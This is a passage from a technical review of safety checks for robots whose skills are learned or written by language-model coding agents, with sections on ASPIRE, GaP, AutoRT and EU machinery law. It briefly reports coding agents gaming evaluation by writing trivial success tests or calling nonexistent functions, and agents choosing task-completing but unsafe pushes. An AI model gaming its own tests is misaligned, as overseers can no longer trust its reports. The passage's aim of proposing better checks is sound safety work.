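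The team also had people label 240 videos as safe or unsafe and compared the labels with automatic checks. The checks flagged almost 99% of the runs that people called unsafe, and people agreed with about 96% of the flags. Where the two differed, the people may have been wrong. The checks could read exact positions and forces from the simulator, and Luo and colleagues point out that brief contacts and small gaps are hard to see on video. Each video also came with its safety requirement, so the reviewers knew what to look for, but someone watching a newly discovered skill would not have that information.

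People disagree even about simpler matters, such as whether a robot completed its task. At the Toyota Research Institute, a second group rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real robot runs. They disagreed with the original evaluators on 2.3% of success verdicts and 6.3% of detailed questions, such as whether the robot had dropped an apple. An error rate of 2% is small next to a 50% success rate, but it would be a serious problem for anyone trying to show that a hazard occurs less than 1% of the time.

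AI models can watch far more video than people can, but their judgement of hazards is uneven. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) tested them on 400 robot actions that people had labelled, and reports that the best can reliably judge whether an action succeeded, but that explaining the physical cause of a failure is harder. *WAtcher* (2026) tested the harder task of spotting danger in advance. When a knife was about to cut near a person's hand, eight of ten AI models caught every hazard. But seven of those eight also raised the alarm in at least 86% of the safe cases, apparently because they responded much more to the knife than to the hand. The eighth, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, did so in 14%. Seven models missed every case in which a mug would strike a rack.

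The models also did worse when they received the planned movement as joint angles. Most found no more than 5 of 17 collisions between a robot's two arms, and the best found 11. URSA's policy outputs target joint positions, so a reviewer should show such a model the resulting movement, not just the commands.

### A workable review

Automatic screening comes first because it takes little effort and can measure what people can't see. Engineers can run every skill many times in simulation, along with every pair of skills, and flag falls, hard contacts, joints near their limits and sudden jumps in motor current. The thresholds should be strict, since a false alarm at this stage takes up only a few seconds of a reviewer's time.

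Random tests are inefficient at finding rare failures, so the next step is to search for the worst cases deliberately. A search program varies friction, load, starting posture and the moment of switching, and concentrates on the combinations that bring the robot closest to failure. *ROBOGATE* (2026) does something similar for robot arms. It searches in two stages for the boundary where a policy succeeds half the time, then estimates the risk of failure elsewhere. A search for hazards to people would need a boundary at a far lower failure rate. The results of such a search can't go into the formula for clean trials because the cases are not a random sample, so finding no failures is encouraging but doesn't give a failure rate.

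*ROBOGATE* also sets conditions for release, including at least 92% successful grasps, no more than 3% drops and no collisions. Setting these limits in advance is good practice because people are tempted to excuse a failure once they have seen it. But "no collisions" means little without a stated number of trials. A robot that collides in 5% of trials has a 36% chance of completing 20 trials without a collision.

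People then inspect the flagged skills and a random sample of the others. If screening flagged 5% of URSA's 4,096 entries, watching those 205 clips would take 43 minutes, and watching 300 of the rest would take about an hour. If the reviewers found nothing harmful in the 300, up to about 37 harmful skills could remain among the unflagged entries. The sample therefore mainly tests the screening. If it reveals even one serious hazard, the engineers need to add a new check and screen everything again.

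*RoboGaze* (2026), a project that rates computer-generated robot videos, is a good model for organising this inspection. Its seven reviewers had four hours of training and practised on 30 clips. Two reviewers judged each clip separately, without knowing which system had produced it, and a senior reviewer, also unaware of the source, settled disagreements under rules written in advance. For a safety review, it would be useful to show contact forces beside the video, because a second reviewer helps with lapses of attention but not with forces that the video doesn't show. Mixing in some clips with known hazards would also reveal how often reviewers miss one.

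Keeping fewer skills is the simplest way to make the review manageable. If the robot may use only 50 approved skills, a person can watch all of them in about ten minutes. A real robot could run all 2,500 ordered pairs of skills in about 17 hours. The robot would lose some of the variety that helped URSA's A1 cope with damaged joints, but most jobs don't need 4,096 gaits. The software must also block values of *z* between the approved ones, because nobody has watched the skills they produce.

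### Releasing the robot in stages

Even after a skill is approved, it should be introduced to the real world gradually. A robot dog might start inside a fence with an operator at the stop button, then work at reduced speed among trained staff, and only later move among the public. Each stage changes the conditions, so the count of clean trials has to start again. Three hundred clean runs behind a fence limit how often the robot is likely to fall there, but they are very little evidence of what will happen when a child grabs its leg.

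The number of clean trials required should depend on what the next stage puts at risk. A 1% chance of tipping over may be acceptable on a padded floor but not at the top of a staircase, and 300 clean trials could not justify moving the robot there.

Software can help the operator during the early stages. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes monitors that read signals inside a robot's neural network to detect when an attempt is failing. On a real robot doing a task with a stove, the best monitor caught 8 of 11 failures, typically two seconds before the operator stepped in, and raised one false alarm in 8 successful runs. With so few runs, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 39% to 94%, so the monitor could assist an operator but not replace one. Two seconds is enough to stop an arm, but a walking robot also needs a safe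 way to stop, since cutting its power mid-stride could make it fall.

### Reviewing again after the robot learns more

Approval should apply to one version of the policy. A single network produces all of URSA's skills, so a change that improves one gait can alter any other. Even a list of approved values of *z* can go out of date, as METRA's shifting paths showed.

The Toyota team gave a general robot policy further training on individual tasks, which usually helped. But in one simulated task, turning a cup upside down, the robot did much worse than before the extra training, and in 89 of 200 runs it never left its starting position. Although standing still is harmless, the engineers had no reason to expect this failure and found it only by testing the task again.

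A full review after every update would be expensive, so it helps to test first whether the new version is worse than the old one. Snyder and colleagues developed a method that lets a team stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Both versions attempt the task, and each gets a score between 0 and 1. The evidence starts at 1, and after each pair of trials the program multiplies it by

$$1 + \xi\,(r_1 - r_0)$$

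where *r*₁ and *r*₀ are the two scores and ξ, between 0 and 1, sets how boldly the test bets on a difference. To look for a loss of safety, *r*₁ would be the old version's safety score and *r*₀ the new one's. If the old version scores 0.4 higher every time and ξ is 0.5, the evidence grows by a factor of 1.2 per pair and passes 20 after 17 pairs. If the new version is in fact no worse, the evidence has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the team checks.

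In data from real and simulated robots, the method needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests that fix the number in advance. It also worked faster with graded scores than with simple success-or-failure scores. For safety, a graded score could be based on peak contact force, which would show a robot becoming rougher before it injured anyone. A test that finds no difference is weaker evidence, because 17 pairs of trials could easily miss a new fault that appears once in 1,000 runs.

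## Robots whose tasks, rewards or code are written by language models

A language model can take over the design work by writing a reward function, a list of tasks or a complete control program. People can read all of these, whereas skills stored in a neural network are slow to review. A person usually still names the task, so this is not strictly unsupervised skill discovery, but it raises a similar safety problem because no person chose the robot's movements.

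### Written rewards and proposed tasks

In *Eureka* (2023), Ma, Liang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a task description and the simulator's source code, and asked it to write reward functions. A program trained a policy with each one, reported the results to GPT-4 and asked for better versions. The resulting rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. This removed most of the human work of designing rewards, but only the reward function was readable, because the policy was still a neural network.

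*DrEureka* (2024), from a largely overlapping team, prepared such policies for real robots. It added a safety instruction to the language model's prompt, because a reward for speed alone can produce gaits that overload the motors. The language model also set how widely the simulated physics varied. A Unitree Go1 trained this way could balance on a yoga ball. Training can still trade the resulting safety terms in the reward against speed, as it can with any fixed penalty.

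AutoRT, which Google DeepMind presented in 2024, also used language models to propose the tasks. A robot drove around an office building, a vision model described what was in view, and a language model suggested tasks to do there. The robot then attempted one using a scripted routine, a learned policy or remote control by a person. Over seven months, up to 20 robots at a time made 77,000 attempts at 6,650 different tasks.

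DeepMind gave the language model a written list of rules, which it called a constitution. The list began with a version of Isaac Asimov's law against injuring people, and ruled out tasks involving people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances. In tests with hazardous scenes, the share of safe tasks was highest when the model received the rules twice, once while proposing tasks and again while screening them. Some unsafe tasks still passed the screening. A screen that wrongly passed 1% of 6,650 tasks would let through more than 60 unsafe ones.

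DeepMind added two other safeguards to the rules. The robots stopped automatically when the force on their joints passed a threshold, and a supervisor with a physical stop switch kept every active robot in sight. Both safeguards still work after the language model has misjudged a task, which makes them more valuable than better-worded rules.

### ASPIRE: agents that debug robot programs

The main systems of 2026 write the control program itself. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ASPIRE*, describe one from NVIDIA and four American universities. Its coding agents write Python programs out of ready-made functions for seeing, planning and moving. People supply the list of tasks, the functions and the test for success. A coordinating agent picks the next task from the list and assigns another agent to it, which works as follows:

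1. The agent writes a program and runs it in simulation on a small set of practice layouts.
2. Software records each function call, with its inputs, its result and camera images from just before and after.
3. The agent finds the call that failed, repairs the program and runs it again.
4. If repairs stop helping, a search tries several different programs per round and builds on the best ones.
5. The finished program runs on layouts that played no part in its development, usually 50 of them.

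In one household task, the simulated robot had to fetch a radio from a table but never reached it. According to the records, the vision functions had worked but the route planner had returned errors. It did so because the spot chosen for the robot was within about 20 centimetres of the table's edge, inside the planner's collision margin. The agent wrote a routine that tries other sides of the table, and the robot picked up the radio.

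ASPIRE then saves the lesson in a library. Each entry records what the failure looked like, when the advice applies and what to do, often with a few lines of code. Lu and colleagues call these entries skills, though they are closer to repair notes than to the skills in DIAYN or METRA. Agents working on later tasks read them before writing their own programs.

A note has to pass two checks before it enters the library. A fresh agent, working from the note alone, must reproduce the success on the original task. The coordinating agent must also confirm that the repair uses only permitted functions. The first check is a better test than asking the original agent whether its repair worked, but it doesn't test whether the repair causes harm. If a repair works by shoving an obstacle aside, the fresh agent will shove it aside too and approve the note.

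The programs work well in simulation. ASPIRE averaged 72% success on 60 tabletop tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, and 99% on a set of 80 with the later Opus 5.5. Even with the older model, it succeeded in 88% of attempts at each of two household tasks, while programs written by human experts succeeded in 72% and 36%. With Opus 5.5, writing and debugging a tabletop program took about 46 minutes and cost about $11. Programming effort therefore no longer limits how many behaviours a robot can acquire, and checking the behaviours could easily take longer than programming them.

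### Solutions that nobody planned

Lu and colleagues compared how four models and a person solved the same simulated tasks. One task was to put an upright book under a shelf too low for a hand holding the book. The person gripped the book by its top edge, tilted it and slid it in. None of the models found that solution. Opus 5.5 knocked the book flat without grasping it and pushed it under the shelf, which worked in 68% of trials. GPT-6 Astra rolled the book flat, dropped it and pushed it.

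In another task, the robot had to move a plate to the front of a stove, with a bowl and a box in the way. Opus 5.5 pushed both obstacles aside and then pushed the plate, while Astra lifted the plate over them. The two older models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 5, did not complete the task.

These solutions are clever, and harmless with a book and an empty bowl. But the search ranks programs by whether they complete the task, so it does not penalize knocking something over. With a bowl of hot soup, Astra's approach would be much safer than Opus 5.5's, even though Opus 5.5's succeeded 84% of the time and Astra's 62%. *SafeStage* found the same gap between success and safety in learned policies.

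Lu and colleagues report that weaker models kept to grasping and carrying, while stronger ones changed strategy. The robot's movements may therefore become harder to predict as the models improve, even though a person named the task. A list of permitted functions doesn't prevent this, because a program can knock over a book with the same movement functions it uses to pick one up.

Results also vary between runs. When the team ran Opus 4.6 three times from an empty library, the average success rate stayed between 59% and 67%, but the programs for opening a middle drawer succeeded in 0%, 100% and 0% of trials. So an engineer who has approved one program knows little about whether the next one the system writes for that task will work.

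### Graph-as-Policy: rehearsing a factory task

Graph-as-Policy, or GaP, limits the problem further. Chen, Xie and colleagues (*GaP*, 2026) designed it at the University of California, Berkeley, with NVIDIA and Bosch, for jobs in which a robot repeats one task with varying objects, such as packing groceries. People describe the task, specify the robot's surroundings and the range of places where the objects may start, and supply 3D models of the objects.

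One agent divides the task into stages, and other agents build each stage from a library that began with 51 functions. The result is a graph, a diagram of steps joined by arrows that show where data goes and what happens next. Each step specifies the kinds of input it accepts and output it produces, so software can catch a wrong connection before anything moves. No agent changes the graph after it reaches the robot.

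Before that, the graph practises in simulation. Agents examine its failures, change its settings or structure, and test the new version on 100 fresh versions of the task. If success or speed gets worse, the system rejects the change. The score for a run is

$$J = w_s\,I + w_t\,\Phi$$

where *I* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, Φ is throughput (the success rate divided by the time per task), and the two weights set how much each matters. Suppose two graphs both succeed 97% of the time, one taking 40 seconds and the other 30. Their throughputs are 87 and 116 tasks per hour, so the faster graph wins, even if it saves the time by slamming objects down. The score has no term for force or damage.

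This matters because the agents optimise for speed. They cut the time per task by up to 57% without lowering the success rate, partly by changing how long the arm waits to settle between movements. The 100 fresh tests would catch a change that made the robot fail often, but they would have a 61% chance of missing a fault that occurs once in 200 runs. They would not detect even a frequent fault if the task still succeeded.

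The most complex household task was making popcorn, which required the robot to turn on a burner, put a pan on it, wait and turn the burner off. The first graph succeeded in 33% of simulated attempts. When the simulator showed that the gripper was not touching the pan, the agents replaced the grasping function. They then had the vision model look for the pan's handle, and corrected where the robot set the pan down. The success rate rose to 94% in simulation, and a real robot with a real stove succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts. One failure came from an error in planning the arm's movement, and the other from a bad grasp.

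A bad grasp is more serious when a burner is already on. GaP's graphs can include recovery steps, but somebody has to choose suitable ones. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), which also had agents write GaP programs, told them to plan for failure at every stage and suggested a recovery step that "opens the gripper and goes home". This is sensible when the robot is holding a box of cereal, but in the popcorn task it could make the robot drop a hot pan and leave the burner on.

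### Agents that change the test

Chen and colleagues warn that coding agents sometimes cheat by calling functions that don't exist or by writing a trivial test of success. The trivial test is more dangerous because the program appears to work, whereas a missing function makes it crash, which is easy to notice. A badly written reward creates the same problem, but here the agent writes both the behaviour and the test used to judge it.

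GaP reduces this risk by giving graph-writing and testing to separate agents. People could go further by writing the safety tests themselves and preventing agents from editing them. This would bring back a little human work where it is most useful, since one test for excessive force can apply to hundreds of programs.

The graph structure was also essential to GaP's success rate. When one agent wrote an ordinary Python script instead, no attempt succeeded, and when one agent tried to build the whole graph, every result failed the checks before it could run. But these experiments used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model. ASPIRE's agents use stronger models and write ordinary Python successfully. With the best models, the structure may therefore be more useful for review than for getting a program to run. But checking data types can only confirm that a step has received a position, not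 whether that position is above a basket or someone's hand.

GaP's reliability is good but uneven. In simulated crate-washing, it failed in 7 of 150 attempts, compared with 2 for a graph that an expert built by hand. On a real arm, it made 121 of 130 cable insertions, but when it had to fill all seven sockets in ascending or descending order, it completed the sequence in only 6 of 10 attempts.

The cable task did have force limits. The robot explored a socket with less than 10 newtons, pressed with 30 newtons to confirm the insertion and kept sideways forces below 20 newtons while pulling the plug out. These limits are built into the ready-made steps that GaP's agents connected, so they apply in whatever order the agents arrange the steps. Ready-made steps are a good place for such safeguards, and there is no obvious reason to use them only for cables.

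*Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), which presents a competing method, reports that GaP did much worse on real assembly and cube-handling tasks, failing to complete them. The comparison is limited because GaP's graphs went straight from simulation to the robot, while the ASPIRE programs in the same test received further repairs on the real machine. Still, the result suggests that GaP's success with groceries may not carry over to a new robot and new objects.

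### The rod that fell over

A control program can work in simulation and still fail when the robot touches a real object. Zhang (2026), a reporter for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes a later Berkeley experiment in which a robot had to wipe ink off a metal rod with a sponge. Researchers gave OpenAI's Astra model a video of a real robot doing the job and access to a simulator. In less than an hour, Astra built a simulation that reproduced the job, including the way the sponge deforms. GaP then wrote a control program and improved it in that simulation, and the real robot wiped the rod successfully.

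In one test, however, the robot misjudged the rod's weight and knocked it over. The researchers gave the video of the failure to the AI, which revised the simulation and the program for another test. Zhang does not report how that test went.

A little mechanics shows why this error is hard to find by reading code. If a rod stands freely and does not slide, a sideways push tips it over when

$$F > \frac{m\,g\,w}{2h}$$

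where *F* is the force of the push, *m* the rod's mass, *g* the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 metres per second squared), *w* the width of its base and *h* the height of the push. Take a rod 4 centimetres wide, pushed 20 centimetres above the table. If it weighs 2 kilograms, it tips at about 2 newtons. If it weighs 1 kilogram, it tips at about 1. A program that wipes with 1.5 newtons would therefore pass every rehearsal with the heavier rod and knock over the lighter one every time, without a single faulty line of code.

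The error would be in the simulation, and a video may not be enough to prevent it, because a hollow rod and a solid one can look identical. A person would probably touch the rod gently before wiping it. A program could do the same, or it could vary the simulated weight widely and keep only movements that work across the whole range. Chen and colleagues' original GaP did not vary the physics, on the grounds that the workcell and objects were known in advance, but that assumption would not hold for a rod of unknown weight.

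Learning from the video was a reasonable response, but it required an accident first. The same approach would have been unacceptable if the robot had knocked over a person.

### One update, many robots

According to Zhang, the parcel-sorting company Ambi Robotics already uses GaP to analyse sorting data and update its robots' behaviour. Tests suggested that each robot would sort more than 15,000 extra parcels a year, and the company has installed the updates on about 30% of its American fleet. At 500 items an hour, which Chen and colleagues give as the industry standard, the gain amounts to about 30 hours of extra work a year. This is useful to a business but small, and the figure doesn't cover damaged parcels or injuries.

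Ken Goldberg, a senior author of GaP, co-founded Ambi Robotics. According to an article on the company's website, simulators cannot reproduce every property of real objects. For that reason, the company keeps collecting data from its robots as they sort.

Rare errors add up across a fleet. Suppose an update makes each robot drop one extra parcel in every 10,000. At 500 parcels an hour, one robot would drop an extra parcel every 20 hours, while 100 robots would drop five an hour. The company would also notice the problem much sooner with 100 robots, provided it records drops. Updating only part of the fleet first would limit the number of drops and let the company compare the updated robots with the rest. This works best if the company chooses the first group at random and can restore the old version quickly.

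Shared libraries can spread errors more quietly. ASPIRE's second agent checks a note only once, when it enters the library, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that notes may later become outdated or misleading. They tested how libraries built from 0, 25, 50 and 90 earlier tasks affected the first program written for a new one:

| Simulated task | No library | 25 tasks | 50 tasks | 90 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
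| Average of ten tasks with changed instructions | 9% | 22% | 29% | 38% |
| Soup and tomato sauce | 78% | 68% | 2% | 70% |
| Mugs on two plates | 16% | 28% | 8% | 0% |

Average performance improved steadily, but performance on some tasks fell sharply. The library may not be the only cause, since the drawer results show that programs can vary a lot even without one. For an engineer approving a new program, though, the size of these changes matters more than their cause. A growing library does not make every task more reliable, so old approvals can't simply carry over to programs written with the new version.

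Harmful advice could spread in the same way. Agents that follow a note about pushing clutter aside may push a cardboard box today and a glass jug next week. Each note carries a record of the task it came from, so engineers could trace and delete it. They would also need to find every program that had already used the note, because deleting it would not change those programs.

### What people can learn by reading the code

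Several parts of a safety review are easier with code than with a network's weights. A reviewer can search a program for forbidden functions, see where it limits force and compare two versions line by line. Changing one step usually leaves the others unchanged, whereas further training can alter every skill in a network such as URSA's. A reviewer might also have spotted the command that pushed the box away from the plate, without watching hundreds of trials.

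But much of the robot's behaviour depends on the library functions that the program calls. GaP's library includes fifteen functions for perception and five for planning grasps, many of them neural networks. If the code tells the robot to find a pan and grasp it, a reviewer cannot tell from the code where the fingers will close. In the popcorn task, asking for the pan's handle instead of the pan changed which part the robot tried to hold. A reviewer could understand both requests and still not know how the vision model would respond to either in bad light.

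People can therefore learn much more from readable code about what a robot will attempt than about what will happen when it touches an object. They still have to test the program on physical objects, and a few trials without problems are still only limited evidence that it is safe.

The advantage shrinks further if the program is not finished when the robot starts, because no one can approve the complete program beforehand. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026) distinguishes programs written before use from systems in which a general AI model stays in control throughout the task and can respond to new observations. This flexibility is clearly useful when instructions are vague. The paper's system of the second kind, AMP1, completed 84.0% of a set of vaguely worded tasks with Gemini 4 Argon and 79.8% with Opus 5.5, while FLUX 3 Action, a policy learned from robot data, completed 28.4%.

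ASPIRE wrote complete programs for most tabletop tasks, but for household tasks it wrote each block of code after seeing the result of the previous one. GPT-6 Astra also chose actions one at a time when it used a real two-armed robot to solve a Rubik's Cube. The first attempt failed after almost 51 minutes, and the next two succeeded in 39 and 77 minutes. The average time per completed turn fell from about 17 minutes to 3 as the model wrote itself notes on holding the cube and recovering from slips. Reviewers could read those notes but couldn't know in advance which movement the model would choose after a slip.

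### Safeguards on the real robots

These systems still need substantial human work once they leave simulation. For the cube, a person gave initial guidance, scrambled the cube and reset the scene between attempts. Lu and colleagues say that real robots still need reliable detection of success, safe resets, safety monitoring and upkeep of their calibration. Coding agents in *ENPIRE* have written some reset routines, but these don't replace a person who can stop the arm.

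Notes from simulation reduced the programming effort on a real robot. A relevant note raised the success rate from 13 to 19 out of 20 for lifting a soda can, and from 0 to 11 out of 20 for a drawer task. The drawer task still failed 9 times out of 20, which is far too often for unattended use.

The control software for ASPIRE's cube experiment had sensible restrictions. The arms could not move until somebody enabled movement when starting the server. The agent could call only listed functions, and the software refused a second movement command while one was in progress. It also marked old or missing camera images, so the agent could avoid acting on an outdated view. However, "success" from a movement function meant only that the arm had completed its movement. The agent had to judge from images and other readings whether the task had succeeded. A foundation model making that judgment can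 overlook forces that a camera doesn't show.

| System | What people still supply | Main safeguards | Important gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRT | Robots, written rules and supervision | Task screening, automatic force stop, person with a stop switch | Some unsafe tasks pass the screening |
| ASPIRE | Task list, functions, success tests and real-world resets | Permitted functions, a second agent's check, movement off by default | No stated limit on contact force and no detection of people |
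| GaP | Task, object models, starting positions and scoring weights | Type checks, simulated rehearsal, rejection of worse updates | No safety term in the score |

AutoRT, the oldest of the three systems, has the strongest protection against a wrong decision by the language model. The two newer systems are designed more to make programs succeed. Their checks can prevent accidents caused by crashes or missed grasps, but offer little protection against a program that completes its task in a harmful way.

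Some of the missing checks would be easy to add. GaP's simulator already records contacts and the position of every object before and after each step. Software could use those records to reject any program that moves an object it was not instructed to move, or presses harder than a limit set by people. In ASPIRE's plate task, this check would have rejected pushing the bowl and box aside but allowed Astra's lift over the top. It would not have protected the metal rod, which presumably stayed upright in the simulation. To protect the rod, the real arm needs its own force limit, set low enough for the lightest rod it might encounter.

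## European machinery law on robots that keep learning

Researchers mostly chose their own safeguards for these robots. Companies that sell them in Europe will have less freedom from 20 January 2027, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006. The regulation covers most machines with powered moving parts, from circular saws to warehouse robots. Before selling a machine, its maker must assess the risks, meet a long list of safety requirements, document the evidence and attach the CE mark. Machines designed specially for research and used temporarily in laboratories are exempt, and this exemption would probably cover a robot like D'Kitty.

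The recitals of the EU Machinery Regulation, the introductory paragraphs that explain its purpose, describe machines that work on defined tasks in structured surroundings but can learn new actions there. Several requirements apply to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", a phrase the Regulation does not define.

### What the maker has to do

The risk assessment must cover hazards that could arise later in the machine's life if they are foreseeable at the time of sale and come from an intended evolution of its behaviour. For example, the maker of a robot meant to find new ways of lifting crates must consider the risk that it drops them. The maker's duties are less clear for a skill that nobody could have foreseen, although the general duty to prevent hazardous situations still applies.

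The control system of a self-evolving machine must also meet three special conditions:

- It must not make the machine act outside "its defined task and movement space".
- Safety systems based on software must record data about their safety-related decisions. The data must be kept for a year, so that authorities can ask for it when they check compliance.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

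The duty to keep records covers the safety system but not ordinary skills. If a robot crushed someone's hand while performing a shove it had learned, the law would require data from the system that should have detected the person, but may not require a record of which skill was running.

Under another requirement, which applies to every control system, neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even during a learning phase. Read strictly, this forbids a robot from learning a dangerous skill even once, yet a robot usually finds out that a skill is dangerous by trying it. Where the state of the art makes a requirement impossible to meet, the Regulation asks the maker only to come as close to it as possible.

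Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must also communicate to its operators, in a way they can understand, what it is going to do and why. This is difficult for a newly discovered skill, which is identified only by a value of *z* until a person has watched it and named it.

### When an outside body must assess the robot

Makers can assess most machines themselves. The main exception for learning machines concerns safety functions, which carry out protective measures and whose failure could increase a risk. One example is a network that stops the robot's arm when it detects a person in camera images. If such a system is self-evolving and uses machine learning, a notified body (an independent organisation approved for this work) must assess it. The assessment covers only that system.

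A network that lifts crates does not perform a safety function, however dangerous its movements might be:

| Learned part | What it does | Outside assessment if self-evolving? |
|---|---|---|
| Skill policy | Lifts and carries crates | No |
| Safety critic used only in training, as with AMBIDEX | Shapes the skills before sale | Probably not |
| The same critic used as a filter on the finished robot | Blocks actions that could hurt people | Yes |
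| Person detector | Stops the arm when someone comes close | Yes |

A company could therefore take a robot that learned all its movements without supervision, fit it with an ordinary laser scanner, carry out its own assessment and sell it. Concentrating on the safety system makes sense because a reliable one protects people whatever skill the robot is running. But it protects them only from hazards it can detect, and no one outside the company has to examine the skills.

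### A warehouse robot that goes on learning

Suppose a company sells a wheeled, one-armed robot that moves crates of up to 10 kilograms from shelves to a conveyor belt. It comes with 50 reviewed skills. At night it practises with a reward for variety and adds about ten skills a week. An ordinary laser scanner slows the robot when people approach and stops it if they come too close.

The maker could document a good deal:

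| Subject | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| Foreseeable hazards | Kinds of skill that appeared when many simulated copies practised for the equivalent of years, such as throwing crates or pushing shelves |
| Movement space | A map of permitted aisles, with limits on reach, height and speed that learning cannot alter |
| Defined task | Which objects the robot may move, where it may put them and how hard it may press |
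| Records | A year of decisions by the software that controls slowing and stopping, plus the skill and network version in use |
| Correction | A way to stop the learning, a list of blocked skills and a stored copy of the version sold |

As autonomous mobile machinery, the robot must work inside a protected enclosure or detect people, domestic animals and obstacles nearby, and some robots must do both. Where a remote supervisory function is relevant, the robot may operate only while that function is active. The supervisor must receive an alert when something dangerous happens and be able to stop the robot, but does not have to watch it continuously.

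The movement space is fairly easy to define with coordinates, but the task is harder to define. Suppose the robot discovers that it can throw a crate onto the belt from two metres away without leaving its aisle. A broad definition of the task, such as "handling crates", allows throwing and so gives little protection. A narrow one, such as "lift the crate, carry it at walking pace and set it down", forbids throwing along with almost every other new skill, which defeats the purpose of discovery.

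A definition based on effects would work better. The maker could allow any movement in which the crate stays in the gripper until it rests on a surface, no other object moves and the contact force stays below a limit. This would rule out throwing without requiring a particular way to lift. But like AMBIDEX's five rules, it covers only the harms that somebody has thought of.

Night practice raises a more basic problem, because a reward for variety reinforces movements that serve no task. The maker could declare practice a separate task, done in its own fenced area with no people allowed inside. That seems the most honest solution, but the Regulation defines a machine as something assembled "for a specific application", and a robot with an open-ended repertoire fits that definition poorly.

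Reviewing the new skills would also be a lot of work. If the company sold 200 such robots, they would produce 2,000 skills a week. At 12.5 seconds each, the footage would run to about seven hours, which is manageable. But running each new skill before and after each of the original 50 would take almost 1,400 hours of robot time a week, enough to occupy nine robots day and night. After six months, each robot would have about 260 skills it did not have when it was sold, and these could differ from robot to robot.

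A safer arrangement is to let the robots practise but lock every new skill until the maker has reviewed it. The maker would then release the skill to customers in stages, as an update, and the fleet would stay uniform.

The Regulation also covers changes after sale. If someone makes a change that the maker did not plan, and it creates a hazard and requires certain new protective measures, that person takes on the maker's legal duties. A company that designed its robot to learn would find it hard to call the results unplanned, so it would probably remain responsible. A warehouse owner who unlocked learning that the company had disabled would be more likely to take on those duties.

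### Does freezing the robot change the answer?

Freezing a robot's network means that it stops changing before sale. The maker can then review one repertoire of skills and know that every robot has it, and the review stays valid until the next update. Freezing does not remove the risk from new combinations of skills or from unfamiliar surroundings.

It is disputed whether the rules on outside assessment still apply to a network once it is frozen. According to the recitals, they should not apply to software that cannot learn or evolve and is programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen network meets the first condition because it can no longer learn, but it may not meet the second because nobody programmed its behaviour in the usual sense.

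The testing company Intertek (2025) argues that a frozen network still counts as self-evolving because its behaviour came from learning, and it explicitly includes frozen reinforcement learning. The Danish Technological Institute takes a similar view in *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions*, where its working definition covers machine learning both before and during use.

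A good argument against this reading is that the Regulation refers to self-evolving behaviour "using machine learning approaches", and the word "self-evolving" would add nothing if every learned network were self-evolving. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation* also treats machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as separate properties. However, the recitals justify outside assessment partly by these systems' opacity and dependence on data, and freezing a network removes neither problem.

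The law's wording better supports the narrower reading, although the reasons given for that wording support the wider one. Intertek and DTI, which favour the wider reading, sell assessment services and so have a commercial interest in it. But a national authority might agree with them, so a maker with a learned safety function would be wise to plan for outside assessment.

Freezing the warehouse robot would change which duties apply, but not who does the assessment, since its safety functions are not learned. On the narrower reading, the special rule about a robot's task and movement space would not apply to a frozen robot, though the maker must still assess and reduce the risks of all its skills.

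### Guidance and the AI Act

Official guidance could settle the question in practice, although the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) confirmed that the guide to the Regulation will not be binding. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that on 5 November 2026 the expert group endorsed four chapters on subjects such as cybersecurity and seat belts. The editors had not yet agreed on the text about AI safety functions, and the text on autonomous mobile machines was unfinished.

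Makers also rely on harmonised standards. If the European Commission has listed a standard in the EU's *Official Journal*, a machine that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. In April 2026 the Commission was reviewing about 670 older standards for use under the new law, and planned to attach restrictions to those that fall short on matters such as AI safety. A robot could therefore follow a listed standard in full and still need separate evidence about its learning.

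The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, will affect robots less directly than lawmakers first intended. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, removed machinery from the products to which the Act's detailed rules for high-risk AI apply directly. The Commission must instead add requirements to the machinery law that reflect the Act's rules on matters such as human oversight, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that, in principle, a maker will not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

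Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects to the change because AI now performs many safety-critical functions in machinery, and workers could die if it fails. How much protection they lose depends on the rules the Commission writes. The same amendment also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for other products to August 2028. For up to 18 months after January 2027, makers of learning robots may have only the general wording of the 2023 regulation to work with.

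The new requirements also may not cover ordinary skills. The European Union explains in the amendment that AI meant solely for automation or better performance does not fulfil a safety function. Monitoring after sale would be especially useful for a robot that keeps changing, but the warehouse robot might not qualify for it.

### Limits that hold whatever the robot has learned

ISO 10218:2025, the international safety standard for industrial robots, avoids much of this uncertainty because its main protections limit what the machine can do physically, without requiring anyone to predict its skills. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the whole installation, including the tool and the objects the robot handles. For the warehouse robot, the standard would apply to the arm, while the wheeled base would also need to meet rules for driverless vehicles.

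One method is to keep the robot away from people while it is moving fast. Sensors measure the distance to the nearest person, and the robot slows down or makes a protective stop before that person can reach it. In simplified form, the minimum distance is

$$S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + b + c$$

where *v*ₕ is the person's walking speed, usually taken as 1.6 metres per second, and *v*ᵣ is the robot's speed towards the person. The system takes time *t*ᵣ to react and the robot then takes time *t*ₛ to stop, covering a braking distance *b*. The allowance *c* covers measurement errors and outstretched hands.

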